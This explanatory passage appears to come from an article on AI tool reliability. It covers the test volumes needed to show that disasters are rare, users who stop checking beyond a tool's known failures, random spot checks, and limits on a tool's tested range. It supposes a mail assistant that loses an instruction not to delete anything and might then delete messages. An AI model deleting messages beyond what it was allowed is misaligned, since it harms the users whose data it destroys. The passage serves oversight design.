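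Designers should also know how much testing supports a claim that disasters are rare. If a tool completes 1,000 tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks without one. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could verify just by waiting for accidents. Removing a mail assistant's permission to delete is usually easier than proving that the assistant will almost never misuse that permission.

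### Failures outside the tested range

All these measures can make a tool seem predictable in conditions nobody has tested. As users get to know its usual failures better, they see less reason to check anything else.

In the earlier example, the program misreads only handwritten invoices, so its user checks the 100 handwritten ones in each batch of 1,000 and accepts the other 900. Then a new supplier starts sending printed invoices with an unusual layout, and the program misreads 10 of them in each batch. The user misses all 10, at a cost of 500. A user who had never found a pattern in the program's errors might have checked every invoice and caught them.

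Random checks outside the known trouble spot offer some protection. If the user also checks a random 5% of the printed invoices, about 45 extra checks per batch, the user has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the new errors in the first batch and about a 79% chance within three batches. The checks would rarely be worth the effort if nothing changed, but they can reveal that the old rule no longer describes all of the failures.

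Designers can also publish the range they tested and make the tool stop or ask for help outside it. A mail assistant tested on inboxes of up to 500 messages could stop when given 5,000. This would have protected someone who moved from a small test inbox to a real one, provided the designer had chosen the right thing to count. Compaction depends on the total amount of text, so an inbox with only 200 very long messages could also trigger it. That inbox would fall within the tested range, so the assistant would run and might still lose the instruction not to delete anything.
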